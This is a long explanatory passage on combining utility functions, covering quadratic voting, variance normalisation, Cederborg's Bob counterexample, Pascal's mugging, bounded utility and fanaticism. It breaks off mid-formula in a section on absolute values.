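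The theoretical case for the quadratic price, under which v votes cost v², comes from the statistician Steven Lalley and the economist Glen Weyl. They consider a choice between two options in which voters pay with something they value outside the election, such as money. Suppose changing the result is worth u to a voter, and each extra vote raises the chance of changing it by p. The voter keeps buying votes until the cost of the next one, about 2v, equals its expected benefit, pu, which gives v = pu/2. If p is roughly the same for everyone, each person's votes are proportional to how much they care, and the option with the larger total benefit gets more votes. A cubic price would give the voters who care most too little influence, because votes would rise only with the square root of u.

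In practice, p depends on what everyone else does. Lalley and Weyl prove that when voters know their own stakes but not other people's, the expected loss compared with the best decision shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of voters. Part of the remaining loss can come from an extremist, a voter with stakes so large that they would buy enough votes to reverse the result alone. The chance that such a voter exists becomes very small as the electorate grows. But the proof assumes that stakes have a fixed upper limit, which excludes Nozick's monster.

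Money also brings back the problem of comparing people's well-being. If a dollar matters ten times as much to a poor voter as to a rich one, the rich voter will buy ten times as many votes when the same amount of well-being is at stake. Pivato (2009), in *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, makes this objection to voting schemes that measure the strength of a preference by willingness to pay. A wealthy minority can buy the policy it prefers. Giving everyone the same number of credits prevents this, but the credits have no value outside the ballot, so Lalley and Weyl's result no longer applies directly. Equal credits also give someone who cares deeply about every issue no more votes than someone who hardly cares about any.

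A more practical objection is that voters can collude. Suppose ten legislators each have 100 credits and a different favourite bill. If each spends everything on their own bill, each bill gets ten votes. If they agree to spend ten credits each on every bill, each legislator buys about 3.2 votes per bill, and every bill gets about 32. They have more than tripled their influence without caring any more about the bills. In general, k people who coordinate this way multiply their votes by the square root of k. A caucus of 41 colleagues who see each other every day could easily arrange this.

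A secret ballot makes such agreements harder to enforce, because a legislator could promise to support all ten bills and then spend every credit on one. But secrecy doesn't protect against one person who controls ten accounts, so anyone running a quadratic vote also needs a reliable way to check who the voters are.

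## Equal variance and the person with a single wish

Unlike range normalisation, which looks only at a person's best and worst outcomes, variance normalisation takes all the options into account. It replaces each utility function u with

v(x) = (u(x) − mean) / σ

where the mean is the average of u over n options, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely u spreads around that average:

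σ = √( sum over all options of (u(x) − mean)² / n )

The variance is σ², and every function has a variance of 1 after this step. As under range normalisation, nobody gains from larger units.

Suppose two people rate ten options. The first rates five options at 1 and five at 0, so the standard deviation σ of their ratings is 0.5. The second rates one option at 1 and nine at 0, so σ is 0.3. Variance normalisation divides each person's ratings by their σ, which makes the difference between a good option and a bad one 2 for the first person and about 3.3 for the second. Range normalisation would make both differences 1. Variance normalisation therefore gives the second person more influence over the total because fewer options satisfy them.

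### Equal say

The main defence of this rule is *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* (2020), by Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord. They write mostly about moral theories but think their arguments also apply to people. They begin with the principle of equal say, that theories with equal credence should have equal influence over what an agent does.

This principle is easy to break by accident. Total utilitarianism outweighs a far more credible average view if we assume that the two views agree about worlds containing one person. If we assume instead that they agree about worlds containing 10¹⁰⁰ people, the average view determines almost every decision about population size, however little the agent believes it.

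One objection is that we can be unfair to a person but not to a theory, so if little is at stake according to a theory, perhaps we should represent it that way. The three philosophers disagree about whether equal say reveals anything about how theories really compare. But they think it can still help us choose a scale when there is no true comparison, or when the true one would give somebody too much power. In their example of the second case, we might know that a utility monster's preferences are far stronger than anyone else's and still scale them down out of fairness.

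### Problems with using the extremes

Amartya Sen and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli thought it arbitrary to equalise the distance between the best and worst options. Sen pointed out that one could equally well use the distance from the worst option to the mean, and Sepielli suggested the distance from the mean to the best, as in Armstrong's mean-max method. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject both alternatives because each treats a theory and its mirror image differently.

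For example, suppose one theory rates nine options at 1 and one at 0, while another rates nine at 0 and one at 1. The best option is 0.1 above the mean on the first theory and 0.9 above it on the second. Dividing each theory's ratings by this distance gives the first theory nine times the weight of the second, though each rates only one option in ten differently from the rest. Dividing by the distance between the mean and the worst option instead gives the second theory nine times the weight of the first. Range and variance normalisation both give the two theories the same weight.

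Their argument against range normalisation involves someone with 99% credence in a version of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. On this version of utilitarianism, nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to the door, and a lie would save the person's family.

On the absolutist theory, lying lowers the value of an outcome from 1 to 0, the theory's full range. Suppose a life of agony is as bad as a happy life is good, and the family has four members. Saving them is then worth 4 units out of a utilitarian range of 20 billion, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the range. Absolutism would outweigh utilitarianism by about fifty to one even at a credence of 0.000001%.

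Variance normalisation can avoid this, because most options are far from the utilitarian limits. Suppose σ is only 100 lives on the utilitarian theory, and the absolutist theory forbids half of all options. Saving the family is now worth 0.04 and lying is worth −2. Multiplying by the credences gives about 0.04 and −0.02, so the person lies.

But σ depends on squared distances, so it is very sensitive to rare extremes. If one option in a million is at one of the utilitarian limits, with equal numbers at each, σ is at least 10 million lives. Saving the family is then worth at most 0.0000004, and the person tells the murderer the truth. Variance normalisation therefore gives the right answer here only if the extremes are much rarer than one in a million.

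### Distance from indifference

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues make the idea of equal say precise in two ways. The first measures a theory's say by how far its scores are from being equal, because a theory on which all options are equally good can't affect any decision.

With two options, we can plot a theory as a point whose coordinates are its two scores. Theories that are indifferent, scoring both options equally, lie on a diagonal line. A theory that scores the options 4 and 1 is √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1, from the nearest point on that line, where both options score 2.5. A theory that scores them 3 and 4 is only about 0.7 from the line. To give the two theories equal influence, we shrink the first theory's scores to a third of their size relative to the second's. For n options, the distance is √n times σ, the standard deviation of the theory's scores, so theories are equally far from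 indifference only if their variances are equal.

We could also measure distance by adding up how far each score has to move, ignoring the direction. The closest indifferent theory then gives every option the median score, and equal distances require an equal mean absolute deviation around the median, or MADAM:

MADAM = sum over all options of |u(x) − median| / n

A third measure counts only the largest move and leads to range normalisation. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer straight-line distance because it treats every direction alike, but don't think it is obviously correct.

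How we measure influence matters most for someone who cares about a single option. Suppose a person has enough influence to move all n scores by 1 but uses it all on one score. They can move that score by n if we add the moves, by √n if we use straight-line distance, and by 1 if only the largest move counts. Variance normalisation uses straight-line distance, which limits the sum of the squared moves, so moving a score twice as far takes four times as much influence. This makes it like quadratic voting on options instead of issues.

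### The chance of changing a decision

The second way uses the idea of voting power, which is the chance that one vote decides an election when we know nothing about the other votes. Suppose an agent's credence in a theory rises slightly. This changes the total's comparison between options A and B in proportion to |u(A) − u(B)|. If we know nothing about the other theories, the chance that the change reverses the comparison is also proportional to |u(A) − u(B)|. Giving every theory the same chance of changing decisions therefore means equalising the mean absolute difference between two options:

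MD = sum over all ordered pairs of |u(A) − u(B)| / n²

However, a theory can matter more in some decisions than in others. A utilitarian would much rather decide whether a million people die than whether someone gets pricked with a pin. To account for this, we can multiply the chance of reversing each comparison by the gain from reversing it. This gain is |u(A) − u(B)| again, so the differences are now squared. The average squared difference over all pairs is twice the variance, so equal expected gains require equal variances. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues find this version more natural, and it does seem odd to give preventing a pinprick the same weight as preventing a million deaths.

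The same reasoning shows when honesty is a person's best strategy. In *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, Armstrong reports that variance normalisation resists lying in some cases where nobody knows the other utility functions, though he says he didn't fully understand why. Even if a person reports false scores, their expected gain is proportional to the sum, over all pairs, of the reported difference multiplied by the true difference. Variance normalisation fixes the sum of the squared reported differences, so the expected gain is highest when the reported differences are proportional to the true ones, as they are when the person is honest.

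Under MADAM, the person would instead do best to put all their influence on whichever option is furthest from their average. Under range normalisation, they would set every score to 0 or 1, as in score voting. This is a strong argument for variance normalisation, but it assumes that each person has only a small effect on the total.

### Bob's wish against 8 billion people

In January 2025, Cederborg published a counterexample on the forum LessWrong about a man named Bob, who gives one option the highest possible utility and all the others the lowest. If these are 1 and 0, and all n options have equal weight, Bob's mean is 1/n and his standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. For large n, the standard deviation is about 1/√n, so his preferred option has a utility of about √n after scaling to unit variance.

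Now suppose everyone else rates half the options at 1 and half at 0. Each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5, and dividing by that means each person can lose at most 2. If all 8 billion of them rate Bob's option at 0, they lose 16 billion in total. Bob still gets his way if √n is above 16 billion, which means n is above about 2.6 × 10²⁰.

A few dozen decisions can produce that many options, because each additional yes-or-no decision doubles the number of combinations. Sixty-eight are enough, and a powerful AI would make far more than that. But Bob has to care about all sixty-eight. If he doesn't mind how the AI makes one of them, that decision doesn't increase his weight, because either answer can satisfy him.

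If a share p of the options satisfies someone and the rest are all equally bad, their wish is worth 1/√(p(1 − p)) under variance normalisation. If we equalise the mean difference instead, it is worth 1/(2p(1 − p)). Under MADAM it is worth 1/p, as long as p is no more than half.

| | Range | Variance | Mean difference | MADAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the options satisfy the person | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
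| One in ten | 1 | 3.3 | 5.6 | 10 |
| One in a million | 1 | 1,000 | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Options Bob needs to outvote 8 billion people | He always loses | 2.6 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Thirty-five yes-or-no decisions are enough for Bob to win if we equalise the mean difference, and thirty-four are enough under MADAM. Under range normalisation, his wish is worth 1 against 8 billion, however many options there are.

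Bob needs far fewer options if the others disagree. Suppose there are a trillion options, and each of the 8 billion people likes a random half of them. After scaling, each person adds 1 or −1 to every option. These mostly cancel out, so the totals have a standard deviation of only about 89,000. The highest total will probably be about seven standard deviations above the average, at roughly 630,000. Bob adds a million to his own option, so it is almost certain to win.

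Bob doesn't have to feel strongly about his one wish. Under equal variance, a man who mildly prefers one exact state of the world, and has no other preferences, gets the same weight as a man who would die for it. Bob also wishes nobody harm, unlike Bill in another of Cederborg's cases.

The rule has an equally strange effect on people who want to avoid something. Suppose one woman would die under one option in a million, another would die under half the options, and neither has any other preferences. The rule assigns avoiding death a value of 1,000 for the first woman and only 2 for the second, because more of the options would kill the second. The problem doesn't arise for the kindergarten children in the version with six options, because each child dies under exactly one option, so the cure still wins.

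### Which options to count

As with the hat colours under mean-max normalisation, these results depend on how we count the options. Suppose only one option in a hundred satisfies Bob, so his wish is worth about 10. If we list each of the other 99 options in a hundred colours of ink, his wish becomes worth about 100. If we instead list only his option in 99 colours, the worth of his wish falls to 2. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a forum post comparing five rules, suggests that such duplicates matter less if the options have weights, because we can then divide an option's weight among its copies.

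Cotton-Barratt and colleagues take such weights from the agent's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before seeing any evidence, so that the scales stay fixed as the agent learns. If Bob's option has a prior probability of 1%, his wish is worth about 10 no matter how we divide up the other options. To outvote 8 billion people, his option would need a probability below about 4 × 10⁻²¹.

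But an exact description of the world could easily be that improbable. Using a prior also means that the less likely an option seemed at the start, the more a person gains from wanting only that option. People have different priors, so we would have to choose one for everybody, and that choice would partly determine how much each person counts.

Armstrong objects that variance normalisation can depend on details that nobody cares about. He measures the variance over complete policies. Suppose a coin toss determines whether the agent can help goal X or goal Y, with equal stakes either way. The two goals then have equal weight. Now suppose that whenever the coin lands tails, the agent also sees a document in one of a hundred equally likely colours of ink. A policy must specify a separate action for each colour. In a random policy, the good and bad actions for Y mostly cancel out across the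 colours, so Y's standard deviation falls to a tenth of its previous value. Y's weight becomes ten times as large, although the ink colour doesn't affect either goal.

This doesn't happen if we calculate the variance separately for each decision and then average the results, as Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer. A hundred rare decisions then count as much as one common decision with the same stakes. They call this the broad approach. The narrow approach sets new scales for every decision, which makes all decisions equally important under every theory. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues think this is wrong because a choice about lying may matter far more to a Kantian than to a utilitarian.

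The narrow approach can also make an agent's choices cyclic. Suppose an agent has 40% credence in a theory that ranks C above B above A, 30% in one that ranks A above C above B, and 30% in one that ranks B above A above C. With only two options available, every theory's preference has the same size after scaling, so the agent chooses the option favored by the theories with more total credence. It therefore chooses B over A and C over B by 70% to 30%, but A over C by 60% to 40%. If it swapped A for B, B for C, and C for a slightly damaged version of A, it would end up worse off according to all three theories.

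In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson similarly objects that several approaches, including variance normalisation, can recommend sequences of choices that are worse in expectation on every theory the agent finds at all credible. Fixed scales would prevent the circle above because the agent would rank everything by a single sum, but it would have to know where each option lies among all the options it might ever have faced. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that they are describing what makes a choice correct, not how to make it. That is a reasonable answer in philosophy, but an AI's designers need a method the AI can calculate.

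A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggested a more promising way to stop Bob, which is to measure the variance over the favourite policies of randomly chosen theories. If we do this with people, Bob's option makes up one in 8 billion of the favourites, however many options exist. His wish is then worth about 89,000, which is enough to outweigh nearly 45,000 people who each like half of the favourites, but not all 8 billion.

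People could try to exploit this method by lying about their favourites. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raised this worry about the random dictator, which also relies on favourites. An agent might name an option slightly worse for itself to reduce the weight of other agents' goals. Under variance normalisation, naming an option that everyone else dreads would increase the spread of their utilities, so their other preferences would count for less.

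### Whether anyone is like Bob

Bob's preferences are strange because, apart from his one wish, he doesn't care at all whether he is comfortable or in agony. If he cared even slightly, his weight would stop growing with the number of options.

Suppose comfort is worth 1 to Bob and his wish is worth m. If he is comfortable under half of the options and few enough of them grant the wish, his standard deviation is about 0.5, so the wish is worth about 2m after scaling. To outvote 8 billion people, he would have to care about his wish 8 billion times as much as he cares about comfort. If he cared a thousand times as much, he could outvote only about a thousand people. This seems to me the best reply to Cederborg's example, at least for humans as they are now.

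It also shows an advantage of variance normalisation, which can preserve the intensity of an unusual wish without reducing the weight of the person's ordinary needs. The woman from earlier cares nine times as much about the number of stars as about her daily life. When she wants the number to be odd, variance normalisation gives her daily life about a ninth of the weight of the man's, hardly better than the tenth under range normalisation. But if she wants one exact number that occurs in a millionth of all outcomes, her wish hardly affects her standard deviation. Her daily life then counts about as much as the man's, and her wish counts nine times as much as that.

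People could still pretend to be like Bob. After scaling, the fruit-lover prefers bananas to strawberries by 0.72 and the neighbour prefers strawberries by 1.22, so they buy strawberries. If the fruit-lover tells the same lie as in score voting, the 0.72 grows to 2.12 and they buy bananas. With enough options, one person could outweigh everyone else in the world this way. The earlier argument for honesty no longer applies, because a single report now decides the result. If everyone lied this way, each person would in effect vote for one option, and the rule would become plurality voting.

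Someone might also become like Bob on purpose, by learning to care about only one thing. Most people would lose far more than they gained, since they would have to give up nearly everything they value. But it might be easy to design a digital mind with a single wish, and whoever designed it could choose the wish.

### Why moral theories are safer than people

Cederborg thinks the problem is serious when many people share a powerful AI but hardly arises between moral theories. We can leave out a moral theory on which one exact state of the world is good and all others are equally terrible, or give it a very low credence. But a person counts as one person, however strange their preferences are. A population of billions may well include someone like Bob, and excluding him because his wish is implausible would deny him the equal say that the method was supposed to guarantee.

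A low credence alone would not be enough. With a hundred yes-or-no decisions, a theory like Bob's has a weight of about 10¹⁵, so even a credence of one in a trillion would leave it with a weight of 1,000. The better protection is that we have no reason to single out one exact state of the world as uniquely good. If we divide our credence equally among all the theories of this kind, each option gets the same boost and the ranking doesn't change. Bob's wish doesn't cancel out like this, because there are far fewer people than possible states of the world, and perhaps nobody wants the other states as he wants his.

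## A tiny chance of vast value, and utility with a ceiling

Range normalisation needs every utility function to have a best and a worst outcome, and variance normalisation needs a finite variance. A function that adds 1 for every life saved may have no best outcome and no finite variance, because there could always be one more life to save. An agent that maximises the expected value of such a function may base its choices on an outcome it considers very unlikely, even if it isn't combining the function with anyone else's preferences.

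### The mugger's threat

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky described this problem in *Pascal's Mugging*, a blog post from 2007. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people if you refuse. The name alludes to Pascal's wager, the argument that any chance of eternity in heaven outweighs any earthly loss, but the stranger's number is finite.

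The arrows are shorthand for repeated operations. One arrow means ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing 7.6 trillion threes, and a fourth arrow repeats the three-arrow operation. The stranger is almost certainly lying. But even if the chance that the threat is real is only 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, multiplying 3↑↑↑↑3 by it still leaves an unimaginably large number, so paying the five dollars saves far more lives in expectation than spending them any other way.

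A natural reply is that bigger claims are less credible. One standard way to make this precise is to halve a hypothesis's starting probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. A 20-bit hypothesis starts at about one in a million. In *Pascal's Muggle*, a 2013 follow-up, Yudkowsky applies this to a stranger who offers to save a googol lives (10¹⁰⁰). If fully describing the stranger's story takes more than 332 bits, its probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰, and the expected number of lives saved is less than one.

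But the stranger could instead offer to save a googolplex lives, or 10 to the power of a googol. Describing that number takes only a few more symbols, but the description would have to be more than a googol bits long for the probability to fall enough to offset the extra lives. The observable universe contains far fewer than a googol atoms. Yudkowsky stresses that the problem only appears with numbers built by at least two exponentiations. The philosopher Nick Bostrom retold the story with an offer of a quintillion (10¹⁸) days of happiness, and Yudkowsky would give that offer a probability below 10⁻¹⁸.

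An agent that ignores strangers still faces the problem, because it can think of such possibilities by itself. If it multiplies the utility of each hypothesis by its probability and adds up the results, the terms can keep growing as the hypotheses become more complex. The sum then doesn't converge, so the agent can't compare its options.

One commenter on the original post objected that refusing to pay might be as likely to save the people as to kill them, but this objection works only if the two possibilities cancel exactly. Another commenter answered that people keep their word more often than chance would predict, and even a tiny difference is enough when the stakes are this large. A third warned that anyone who pays will soon have to pay everybody. This is a good reason for a person to refuse, but an agent that only counts expected deaths would consider losing all its money trivial.

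Most people would laugh and walk away. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool* (2024), a blog post, defends this kind of response, arguing that decision theory breaks down when values are huge and that people can sometimes disregard it without being irrational. That may be right for a person, but Yudkowsky was worried about an AI, which has no common sense beyond what its code produces, so its designers still have to decide what it should do when decision theory breaks down.

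### A ceiling on utility

One solution is a bounded utility function, whose values never pass a fixed limit. For example, let x be the number of units of something good that an agent has, and let

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/100)

As x grows, exp(−x/100) shrinks towards zero, so utility rises towards 1 without passing it.

Suppose the stranger now makes a promise instead of a threat, offering 10¹⁰⁰ units in exchange for the only 5 units the agent has, and the agent thinks there is a 10⁻²⁰ chance that the offer is honest. Keeping the 5 units is worth 1 − exp(−0.05), or about 0.049. The offer is worth about 10⁻²⁰, so the agent refuses. Promising more doesn't help, because no prize can be worth more than 1. The stranger would have to convince the agent that the chance of the offer being honest was at least 4.9%.

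Diminishing returns without a ceiling would not be enough. If x units had a utility of √x, keeping 5 units would be worth about 2.2, and the stranger's offer would still be worth 10⁻²⁰ × 10⁵⁰ = 10³⁰.

The ceiling makes the agent extremely cautious once it has a lot. At 1,000 units, its utility is about 0.99995. A gamble with a 99.99% chance of doubling what it has and a 0.01% chance of losing it all has an expected utility of just under 0.9999, so the agent refuses. It would refuse even if the prize were a googolplex units. No prize would be large enough for it to accept unless the risk of losing everything were below about 0.0045%, or one in 22,000.

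Replacing the 100 in the formula with 10¹⁵ delays this excessive caution. The agent then accepts the gamble at 1,000 units and starts refusing such gambles only at around 10¹⁶. Keeping 5 units is now worth only 5 × 10⁻¹⁵, but this is still more than 10⁻²⁰. However, the later the function levels off, the smaller the probabilities that can sway the agent. If it believed a stranger with a probability of 10⁻¹⁴, it would now hand over the 5 units.

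This function also has no floor, so it offers no protection against the threat in Yudkowsky's original story. Losing 1,000 units from a starting point of zero has a utility of 1 − exp(10), or about −22,000, and utility falls exponentially as losses grow. We can add a floor by making losses mirror gains, so that −x has a utility of −u(x). But the agent would still be too cautious with large gains, and it would also gamble recklessly to avoid large losses. Facing 1,000 units of suffering, it would prefer a gamble with a 99.99% chance of doubling the suffering and a 0.01% chance of escaping it, because the certain suffering has a utility of −0.99995 and the gamble about −0.9999.

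### Timid, reckless or intransitive

A cleverer formula can't avoid this kind of trouble altogether. Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show this in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with a story about a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. Each further swap multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every swap looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the person has a chance below 10⁻²¹ of living another 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, and dies that night.

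With the bounded function, counting each year as one unit, the first five tickets have these values:

| Years of happy life | Probability | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.095 |
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.631 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.997 |
| 10,000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The agent therefore accepts three exchanges and refuses the fourth. Beckstead and Thomas call a theory timid if it implies that an agent should sometimes refuse to swap a prize for a slightly less likely one, no matter how much larger the second prize is. A reckless theory implies that, for any certain gain and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough that having that probability of winning it is better than the certain gain. An agent that maximises expected utility is timid if its utility has a ceiling and reckless if it doesn't.

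The proof starts with any certain gain. Unless the theory is timid, we can lower the probability slightly and make up for it with a larger prize. By repeating this a finite number of times, we can reach any probability above zero. Each prospect is better than the one before it, so if "better than" is transitive, the last is better than the first, which is recklessness. A theory can avoid both timidity and recklessness only by denying transitivity, so that each ticket is better than the previous one but the last isn't better than the first. An agent that ranked tickets this way could trade in a circle, like the one that swapped A for B, B for C, and C for a damaged version of A.

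### Whether every life counts the same

The most natural objection to a ceiling is that value seems to grow in proportion to the number of lives saved, since the millionth person loses as much by dying as the first. If x counts lives in the example, saving the first life adds about 0.01 to utility. After the first thousand, saving another million adds less than 0.00005, which is less than a two-hundredth of what the first life added.

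Beckstead and Thomas find a ceiling more plausible for extra years of one's own life than for the number of people one helps. They find it least plausible for suffering, since another year of agony doesn't seem less bad because many came before it. To stop the mugger, we need a ceiling on total value. Stroppa's limit on how much one individual's well-being can matter would not be enough, because the mugger threatens an enormous number of people and each one counts separately.

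One could say that every life has the same value but that an agent should be averse to risk. The agent would still have to be extremely cautious. Suppose a timid agent has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. We change the plan so that success saves 10,000 lives, except that one success in a hundred saves only 999. Beckstead and Thomas would repeat this change, each time saving ten times as many people in 99% of successes and one fewer in the other 1%. Every step looks like an improvement, but after a thousand steps the agent has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people and otherwise saves nobody. The agent with the bounded function accepts the first change but refuses the second, giving up a 9.9% chance of saving 90,000 more people to avoid a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

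### The defence of fanaticism

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2022) accepts the reckless conclusion. In its main example, a donor with $2,000 can either prevent one death from malaria for certain or fund speculative research into computers that might run blissful minds forever. The research will almost certainly fail, but Wilkinson argues that funding it is the better option as long as its chance of success is above zero.

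He doesn't trust the intuition that this is absurd, because people judge small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence when the chance of a false match was one in a hundred as when it was one in a million. We should therefore be careful with the intuition, but the conclusion may still be wrong.

Wilkinson also argues that multiplying every outcome by the same number should not change which gamble is better. With the bounded function, a 90% chance of saving two lives beats saving one for certain, but a 90% chance of saving 2,000 loses to saving 1,000 for certain, with an expected utility of 0.9 against 0.99995. One of his reasons is that every life counts equally, which is a fair objection to the ceiling. Another is that the units of value are arbitrary, so the ranking of gambles should not depend on them. This reason is weaker,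 because saving a thousand times as many lives changes what happens and not just the units used to measure it. An agent that converts its ceiling whenever it changes units will choose consistently, although it must know how much a life is worth compared with the ceiling.

His most striking arguments concern events that nobody can change. Suppose the function with a ceiling and a floor measures the value of everything that ever happens, and an agent is offered an equal chance of gaining 50 units or losing 40. If the rest of history adds up to zero, the gamble has an expected utility of about 0.03, so the agent accepts it. If life in ancient Egypt was so good that history adds up to 1,000 units, the possible loss lowers utility by more than the possible gain raises it, so the agent refuses. The agent would have to study ancient Egypt before deciding. The original function, which has no floor,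 avoids this problem because adding 1,000 units to everything shrinks all the differences in utility by the same factor. But an agent with that function would give in to the mugger's threat.

A ceiling doesn't even rule out betting on long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose records describe an equally happy past. Its historians can't exclude a conspiracy theory that the past was terrible and somebody forged the records. Suppose the total so far is 3,000 units if the records are accurate and zero if they are forged. One more unit then adds about 10⁻¹⁵ to utility in the first case and 0.01 in the second. Even at a probability of one in a trillion, the conspiracy theory matters about ten times as much to the agent's choice as the accepted history.

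### What recklessness costs

These are serious problems, but a function without a ceiling has its own. In the St Petersburg gamble, a player has a 1/2 chance of winning 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of winning 4, a 1/8 chance of winning 8, and so on without end. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite and the gamble is better than any amount the player could actually win. After playing, the player should therefore swap any winnings, even a million units, for another turn. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads to a gamble that is better than all of its own outcomes, unless the theory violates the even more obvious principle that an option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well whatever happens.

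A reckless agent will also give up any finite amount of value to pursue infinite value. Beckstead and Thomas describe a future in which our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are nearly certain that nobody can create infinite value. They can build an extremely good utopia or spend their resources searching for a way to create infinite value. If they are reckless, they will probably spend almost everything on the search. Each failure will make them more certain that the search is hopeless, but it won't give them a reason to stop.

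A ceiling on utility seems the better choice for an agent that has to act, as long as it is far above the stakes of ordinary decisions. The worst results then arise only in decisions about astronomical amounts of value. An agent without a ceiling could give up everything today for a possibility that somebody has just invented.

### Ignoring small probabilities

An agent could instead ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed this in a 1714 letter. The agent would then ignore the stranger's threat, however large the number in it, and could still value the millionth life saved as much as the first.

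However, the rule depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any reasonable threshold, but those years could unfold in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below it. Ignoring all of them would make the offer worthless. Beckstead and Thomas therefore consider a better version, in which the agent orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores the extremes at both ends except to break ties. With a threshold of 0.001%, those extremes are the best and worst 0.001% of the possibilities.

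Even this version has the strange result that a chance just above 0.001% of saving one life is better than a chance just below 0.001% of saving 10⁸⁰ lives. Since value still has no ceiling, a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize is also better than any certain gain, although that chance is barely higher than the ones the agent ignores.

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues that we can ignore small probabilities because we live only once, and so don't make enough gambles for long shots to pay off on average. Wilkinson finds this reasonable for choices about one's own life but less so for moral choices, because how well the world goes depends on many people's decisions. Suppose an airline ignores risks below one in a million, and a cheaper bolt adds a one-in-two-million risk of a crash to each flight. If the airline considers each flight separately, the bolt seems to have no disadvantage,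 but over ten million flights it would cause about five crashes.

Another of Wilkinson's arguments applies to this approach. Suppose an agent would rank a certain gain at least as high as a tiny chance of a vast one, whatever had happened in the ancient Indus Valley. If the agent is uncertain enough about the value of what happened there, the long shot can give it at least as good a chance of reaching any given total value, and a better chance of reaching some. The agent should then choose the long shot, even though it knows that learning the truth, whatever it was, would end that preference. But the uncertainty has to be enormous. For a certain gain of 5 units and a 10⁻²⁰ chance of the vast one, Wilkinson's condition requires a spread of at least 5 × 10²⁰ units. The objection is therefore stronger against high thresholds than against very low ones.

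### Penalising claims of great influence

Yudkowsky's follow-up considers changing the probabilities instead, with what he calls a leverage penalty. The reasoning comes from the economist Robin Hanson. If X people exist, only a few of them can determine the fate of all the others, so before looking at any evidence, your chance of being one of those few is roughly 1 in X.

Multiplying a probability of 1/X by X lives gives an expected loss of about one life, however many arrows the stranger uses. The story's complexity lowers this further. If it makes the story 10³⁰ times less likely, the expected loss is about 10⁻³⁰ lives. Five dollars could easily do more good than that elsewhere.

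Unlike a threshold, this penalty doesn't treat two almost equal probabilities in completely different ways, and it doesn't make later lives count for less. But it can make good evidence useless. In Yudkowsky's story, a stranger offers to save a googolplex people and proves his powers by opening a fiery portal in the sky, but the listener still refuses to believe the offer. To overcome odds of a googolplex to one, the listener would need about a googol bits of evidence, more than human senses could take in. It would always be more likely that the listener's neurons had rearranged themselves by chance and produced a false experience than that the offer was real.

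The penalty could also make someone reject good science. A physicist in the same story finds simple equations that explain dark energy perfectly, but they imply that our descendants could create a googolplex people. Her colleague rejects the equations because they would give people alive today too much influence over the future.

The penalty causes less trouble at the scale of the universe we know. Yudkowsky supposes the future could contain 10⁸⁰ centuries of life, and that all of it depends on the roughly hundred billion people who have lived on Earth. He puts the prior probability that we are among those people at roughly 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming that takes about 226 bits of evidence, and our eyes send the brain far more than that every second.

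An agent with this penalty can still take the portal into account, because the expected value of the offer rises in proportion to the strength of the evidence. If the portal is 10⁴⁰ times as likely to appear when the stranger is honest as when the stranger is lying, the expected number of lives saved rises from 10⁻³⁰ to 10¹⁰. The agent should now pay, even though it is still practically certain that the stranger won't save anyone. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind unsatisfactory but knows of no better starting point than penalties for both leverage and complexity.

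The penalty also depends on counting people, so it might not apply to a promise of vast pleasure for one utility monster. Yudkowsky suggests that the penalty could instead count points in a chain of causes and effects, and it would then apply if the monster's pleasure involved enough of those points.

### A ceiling does not set a weight

A ceiling limits how much utility one function can assign, but it doesn't determine how much that function counts against others. Suppose Ann and Bob both have the bounded function from earlier, and somebody multiplies Bob's by a million. His ceiling rises from 1 to 1,000,000. Keeping 5 units is now worth about 48,800 to him and the mugger's promise 10⁻¹⁴, so he still turns the mugger down.

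Bob's ceiling protects him from the mugger, but it doesn't stop his preferences from outweighing Ann's when a planner adds their utility functions together. If the planner has 1,000 units to divide between them, Bob gets everything, because his thousandth unit still adds about 0.45 to the total, while Ann's first would add only 0.01. With equal weights they would get 500 each.

Range normalisation would set both ceilings to 1. But giving everyone the same ceiling is a further decision about how much each person should count, and it doesn't follow from the reasons for refusing the mugger.

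Beckstead and Thomas point out that a sum of utility functions has no ceiling if even one function with a positive weight has none. They are concerned with an agent that gives some credence to a reckless moral theory, but the same problem arises when a planner adds up different people's utilities. If 999 out of a thousand people have utilities with ceilings, the mugger only has to promise enough of whatever the last person wants.

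### Values that someone holds as absolute

Some people would say that no amount of comfort could make up for a death. Suppose a woman who holds this view has the utility function

0.999 × exp(−d/100) + 0.001 × c

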